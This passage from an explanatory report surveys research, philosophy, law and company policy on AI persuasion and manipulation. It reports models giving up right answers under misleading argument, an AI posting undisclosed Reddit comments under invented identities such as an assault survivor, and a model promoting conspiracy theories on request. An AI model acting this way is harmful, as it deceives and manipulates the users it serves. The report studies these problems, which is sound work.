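To distinguish learning from giving in, researchers can argue with a model sometimes for the right answer and sometimes against it, much as they do when testing people's truth sensitivity. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way, using multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge, such as law and health, and on safety, where one option was the safe response. Over three turns, prewritten messages argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The researchers asked the question again after each turn but left no record of this in the conversation.

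The table shows how two of the models had answered by the end. The last column is the share of wrong answers a model corrected minus the share of right answers it gave up. A model that agreed with everything or never changed its answer would score zero.

| Model and questions | Right answers given up (per cent) | Wrong answers corrected (per cent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 51 | 85 | 34 |
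| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 97 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 94 | 72 | −22 |

On knowledge questions, the small Llama model accepted almost any argument. GPT-4o was more selective, but misleading arguments still led it to abandon half of its right answers. Its better score may also partly reflect its prior knowledge. It received misleading arguments on questions it had answered correctly and corrections on questions it had answered incorrectly, and it was probably more confident in its correct answers to begin with.

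Tan and colleagues also varied the kind of argument. With the seven open models, repeating the target answer worked about as well as presenting evidence for it. With GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, evidence worked better than repetition. It raised their acceptance of corrections by 7.7 percentage points, but also of wrong answers by 8.7. These two models therefore seem to have responded to the content of the messages without distinguishing good evidence from bad.

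### Training a model when to give way

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B's judgement. They trained one version on examples that rewarded rejecting misleading arguments, and another on a balanced set that also rewarded accepting corrections. They also tried prompting the original model to be cautious and critical. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of right answers the model gave up and the second is the percentage of wrong answers it corrected.

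| Version | Safety questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 / 72 | 97 / 99 |
| Cautious prompt | 81 / 87 | 95 / 99 |
| Trained to resist | 1 / 1 | 7 / 14 |
| Balanced training | 14 / 70 | 74 / 89 |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it keep nearly all its right answers to safety questions and nearly all its wrong ones. A developer who tested this model only with misleading arguments would conclude that the training had worked very well.

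Balanced training produced much better results on safety questions, but the model may have learned to recognise safe answers rather than to weigh arguments. The accuracy of its first answers to these questions, before anyone argued with it, rose from 72 to 89 per cent. On knowledge questions, its first answers were no more accurate than before, and it still gave up about three quarters of the right ones. A model that doesn't know the subject can't learn which side is correct from training on when to give way.

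All nine models came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But the model trained to resist was also hard to persuade, so a lower rate of persuasion isn't enough to show better judgement.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) offers some evidence that resistance and judgement go together. DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacious arguments better than GPT-4 did, and wrote arguments that a third model rated as more logically sound. This compares only two models, though, and the report's conclusions don't depend on whether either would accept a good correction.

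Jones and colleagues' experiments provide a further clue about newer models. Their AI advisers gave up false positions far more often than true ones. An AI that was only yielding to pressure would have given up both about equally often. But the advisers may have dropped the false positions because they already had the right answers, in which case they learned nothing from the participants.

A direct test of mutual learning would give each side evidence that the other lacks, as in the example of the doctor and the model. In half the conversations, the user would have a real examination result, and in the other half only a confident opinion. A model that learns from evidence should change its forecast a lot in the first case and little in the second. Researchers would score both sides' forecasts against what happened to the patient. Some weeks later, they would start a new conversation, with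 any memory the product has left on, and ask the user and the model separately about a similar patient.

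## When is it wrong to move beliefs with an AI, and where do the rules draw the line?

Most people accept persuasion by open argument and object to manipulation, so much of the ethics of AI influence depends on where one ends and the other begins. Philosophers disagree about this, and therefore about whether some kinds of persuasion that AI systems already use are manipulative. European law and AI companies' policies each draw the line somewhere else, and neither requires that the user learn anything.

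### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason leaves out most everyday manipulation. The clearest example of such influence would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, but a guilt trip works only because its target thinks about it. A looser definition, which counts every non-rational influence, includes too much, such as graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing smartly for an interview. Manipulation can even depend on good reasoning. Suppose a politician who never goes to church quotes the Bible in every speech so that religious voters will conclude that he shares their values. They are drawing a sensible inference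 from evidence he planted.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. People can't weigh or guard against an influence they don't know about and couldn't easily find out about, so they lose some control over their own decisions.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it is often obvious. In an example he borrows, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that her father didn't manipulate her, because he either persuaded her with a bad reason (if she could have resisted) or coerced her (if she couldn't). Klenk adds that, on their view, a car salesman stops manipulating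 a customer as soon as she sees through him, even if he changes nothing. Governments that accept this view might then decide to educate customers and leave salesmen alone.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. Iago does this to Othello by making him jealous when his wife is faithful. The account covers people who mislead with true statements, but it does not easily cover nagging, which need not mislead anyone. The pressure account does cover nagging, because it places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this definition leaves open what the two have in common.

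Klenk's own answer is carelessness. On his definition, a person M acts manipulatively towards a person S if

- M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something, and
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S may have for it.

M may even believe that S has excellent reasons. The test is whether M cared if the method would show them to S.

Philosophers developed most of these definitions with people in mind, but an AI system may have no attitude towards its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes AI manipulation along four dimensions without settling on a definition.

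| Dimension | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would increase the system's reward in training | A system can have an incentive and not act on it |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve a goal | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Few users understand AI systems, so it is unclear what they would need to know |
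| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

An incentive to change people isn't enough to make a system manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and needs that incentive to be useful.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation by what the AI produces, which avoids the question of intent. They call output rationally persuasive if it provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to make people's decisions worse or less their own.

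### Four test cases

The accounts come apart when an AI does the persuading. In each of these cases, it succeeds.

- **One-sided facts.** A chatbot that openly campaigns for the road charge tells Maya about the one town where shops did well, and leaves out the four where they did badly.
- **Correction.** A chatbot tells a man that it will try to change his mind, then talks him out of a false conspiracy theory with accurate evidence.
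- **Stealth.** An assistant helping with a household budget slips in a true sentence in favour of basic income, because its operator has secretly told it to.
- **Donation appeal.** A chatbot that openly raises money describes a hungry child and asks the listener to choose an amount. It tells her nothing new about hunger or the charity.

The table shows whether each account would count the case as manipulation.

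| Account | One-sided facts | Correction | Stealth | Donation appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | Only if sympathy is not a reason |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the other towns are hard to find out about | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery | Yes | No | Only if it misleads | No, if the sympathy is fitting |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Only if it uses guilt or nagging |
| Carelessness | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
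| El-Sayed and colleagues | Probably | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The one-sided facts seem to fit both of El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. Everything Maya reads is relevant and true, which sounds like rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking as a feature that can contribute to harmful persuasion, presumably because it can misrepresent the overall evidence. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example of manipulating with the truth. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

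The correction looks innocent on every account except possibly Klenk's, which depends on how the operator chose the method. Suppose the operator rewarded the chatbot only for reducing belief, and would have let it invent evidence if that had worked better. Then the man received accurate evidence only because it happened to work. By Klenk's standard, a developer who trains a chatbot on belief change alone acts manipulatively even in conversations where everything the chatbot writes is true.

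In the stealth case, people can judge the sentence about basic income for themselves, but they don't know that somebody wanted it there, so they have no reason to be on their guard. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation in these terms, as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. The paper studies whether an interface that exposes such tactics during a conversation can reduce their effect on beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't mention hidden objectives, so a true and relevant sentence might not count as manipulation under it.

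The donation appeal raises the question of whether an emotion can be a reason to give. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good decisions take relevant emotions into account, and sympathy is a fitting response to a hungry child. But a fundraiser who would have used a sad puppy instead if it had raised more money would still be careless in Klenk's sense.

Whether someone was manipulated is also separate from whether they learned anything. The donor may have learned nothing from a fair appeal, while Maya learned a true fact about one town from a message that was wrong under most of these accounts.

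### When manipulation is wrong

Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, and this case shows why. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it. Saving a city outweighs it, and in a football match, where everyone expects to be tricked, there may be no objection to begin with. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to put one another at ease.

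Manipulation sometimes benefits people and still seems objectionable, so harm, the most obvious explanation of why it is wrong, can't be the only one. El-Sayed and colleagues address this by separating harm done by the outcome from harm done by the process. An AI might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and she might then develop an eating disorder, which is a harmful outcome even though there was nothing wrong with the process. If a chatbot used invented evidence to talk a man out of a false conspiracy theory, he would end up with a more accurate belief, but the chatbot would have interfered with his ability to make up his own mind.

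Paternalism means influencing people for their own good, whatever they want. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It is hard to say that he has reduced her autonomy overall, because he is helping her keep to a decision she made freely. One answer is that he reduces it briefly and increases it later, which would explain why an honest argument would have been better if it had worked. The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks Irving still wrongs her, because he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether to pursue her own goals.

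Consent can remove the objection to influencing someone. A person who asks an app to nag her about exercise has agreed to the nagging, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people could similarly ask a recommendation system to get them to learn more maths. But her agreement to exercise reminders doesn't cover political messages from the same app. Many ethicists also hold that consent obtained by manipulation is invalid, so on their view a chatbot would not gain valid consent by manipulating users into accepting its methods.

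### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

In *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025), Stafford argued that the large British study and the election experiments, which had recently appeared, were good news for human rationality. Chatbots had changed people's minds mainly with facts and arguments, not with psychological techniques or personal data. Stafford concluded that chatbots persuade people in the same way that other people do, and that no "Words of Power" get past a person's judgement.

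Stafford considers the objection that persuaders will invent the facts they need. He replies that authors have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and people learned not to trust every book. If chatbots push falsehoods, people will trust them less, and the chatbots will become less persuasive. People who hear one side will usually hear the other too. He expects that in the long run the advantage will go to whoever's case best fits the truth.

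Stafford wrote this before experiments in which AI out-persuaded expert humans, and he doubted that chatbots could do so. That result barely weakens his argument, though, because the AI's advantage seems to have come largely from supplying more information. His prediction about trust is weaker, because people can lose trust in a chatbot for its errors only if they find out about them. When Jones and colleagues gave people no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Stafford himself notes that choosing claims by how well they persuade, whether or not they are true, resembles what philosophers call bullshit.

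Critics of persuasion by evidence also object to the number of claims an AI can make. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If Maya took two minutes to check each one, she would need about 74 minutes. Jones and Bergen mention research suggesting that people find an argument more believable just because they have come across it before, so claims that people have no time to check may still influence them.

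Making arguments easy to produce may also make arguments in general less useful. If people could find convincing arguments mostly for true claims, being convinced would be good evidence that a claim was true. Once AI can write a convincing argument for almost anything, being convinced is much weaker evidence, even when the argument is sound.

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) asks what could be wrong with AI that persuades people with genuine arguments, without lying. McKenna doesn't think it is irrational to be persuaded this way. Someone who reads good arguments against a tax and becomes less sure of it has responded to evidence, wherever the arguments came from. McKenna's worry is about who supplies the arguments. Nobody can think of every argument on every subject, so people depend on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", which needs to contain a fair sample from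 each side. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, but very few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could end up deciding which arguments most people meet, and they could distort the sample even if they mean well.

Suppose there are five good arguments for the road charge and five against it. If Maya and her neighbours each ask a different friend, each will hear only some of the arguments, but they can fill in one another's gaps when they talk. If they all ask the same chatbot, and it gives everyone the same four arguments for the charge and one against, nobody on the street will be able to supply the missing ones, even if each of them has reasoned perfectly well.

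In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) similarly expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise. They add that regulation could make this worse, because banning companies from using persuasive AI might leave it to governments and criminals.

A campaign may not need a leading model of its own, since a reward model can make a small, free one considerably more persuasive. But companies with popular assistants can reach far more people.

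The objection from autonomy applies even if every claim is true and fairly selected. According to Jones and Bergen, people who are rationally persuaded understand how and why they changed their minds, while people who are manipulated can't make sense of their own motives. Susser and colleagues accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the threat to autonomy the deeper harm.

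The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that some of the relationships they value most, including romantic ones, begin with a degree of manipulation. McKenna also points out that hardly anyone can think through most issues without help, so complete independence is a poor standard for judging AI.

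Understanding may be a better basis for objecting to AI persuasion. McKenna cites John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. Someone who accepts a sound argument from a chatbot can be rational and still have no answer to the first objection a neighbour raises. But McKenna thinks fears of a general loss of understanding are somewhat alarmist, because nobody has explained step by step why people would stop examining information for themselves.

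### An experiment without consent

A University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum set off a public dispute about consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the people who replied to them. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from earlier posts. One prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members about it in April 2025.

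The researchers argued that the study mattered to society, that it would not have worked if people had known about it, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Research ethics allows some deception, usually when the risk is small, no other method would answer the question, and participants learn the truth afterwards. Members of this forum had also invited others to change their minds.

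But they had not agreed to argue with a machine that invented a life story. In one case it posed as a survivor of sexual assault. Personal experience counts as evidence on a forum like this, so the invented stories were false evidence as well as false identities. The comments therefore count as manipulation on both the trickery and hidden-influence accounts. El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresented identity and fake expertise among the ways AI can deceive people. Members who changed their minds can't easily tell how far an invented biography swayed them.

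Other researchers have found less intrusive methods. In the 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, but they had volunteered for a study. The Zurich team avoided recruiting volunteers because it makes the setting less natural. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the forum's members complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

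### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. A use is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
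- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act doesn't define manipulation. Its wording combines bypassing reason ("subliminal") with trickery ("deceptive"), and adds a condition about harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposed reading "purposefully" as a matter of intent, which a system would show through a systematic pattern of manipulating people to achieve some outcome. Manipulative output produced by chance would not count. The paper also advised against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which usually accompanies manipulation but can be a misleading sign of it. According to the Act's preamble,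 a company can break the ban without intending significant harm.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are closer to the hidden-influence account. They describe manipulation as mostly covert and often exploiting people's weaknesses or biases. They describe persuasion as having open aims and giving relevant, accurate information that people can judge for themselves. This is the closest European law comes to testing whether people are better informed. But the guidelines cover what the system provides, and a company can provide accurate information without anyone learning from it.

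Most of the test cases probably fall outside the ban because the harm is too small. Maya's new rating of the road charge is hardly a decision, and the donor has lost little. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which would not normally count as causing significant harm. The ban can therefore leave paternalistic manipulation legal. A chatbot that used invented evidence to talk a patient out of cancer treatment would be much more likely to lead to a fine.

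The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with manipulation on a larger scale. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who sign agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because the description includes persuasion as well as deception, it might cover one-sided facts that reached millions of voters, though that depends largely on what counts as distortion.

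McKenna foresees a problem for rules that depend on truth or good intentions. Suppose a health authority uses a chatbot to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. People who don't think the vaccine is safe will see propaganda where others see accurate information in a good cause. Such rules are likely to draw regulators into the same disputes as the chatbots.

### How companies treat persuasion

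In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a warning level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. A model would reach this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company's 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues, with about 10,000 participants, measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. These measures correspond to harm done by the process and harm done by the outcome. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed, so a developer who counted only tactics could misjudge a model's influence. Neither measure shows whether participants learned anything.

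OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of a few potentially catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, leaving it to the company's usage rules and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 usage rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Under the Model Spec, models should not pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. That would rule out a one-sided selection of facts in an ordinary answer, but users may still ask for a persuasive essay.

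Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is the closest of these documents to the philosophers' accounts. It tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, so an honest donation appeal would pass. It also includes a version of the hidden-influence test, under which it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing its influence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic allows its models to write one-sided essays on request, but its usage policy prohibits deceiving voters and targeting them individually.

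A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit deceptive uses of their models, but in the conspiracy experiments Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories effectively on request, while GPT-5.2 mostly did not.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a teacher's aim, but it includes no test of whether users can reason better afterwards, and the other rules don't cover this at all. A practical reason is that a company can control whether its chatbot gives accurate and balanced information, but even a good teacher can't guarantee that a student will learn. A regulator could more reasonably require companies to measure what users know after a conversation and publish the results.
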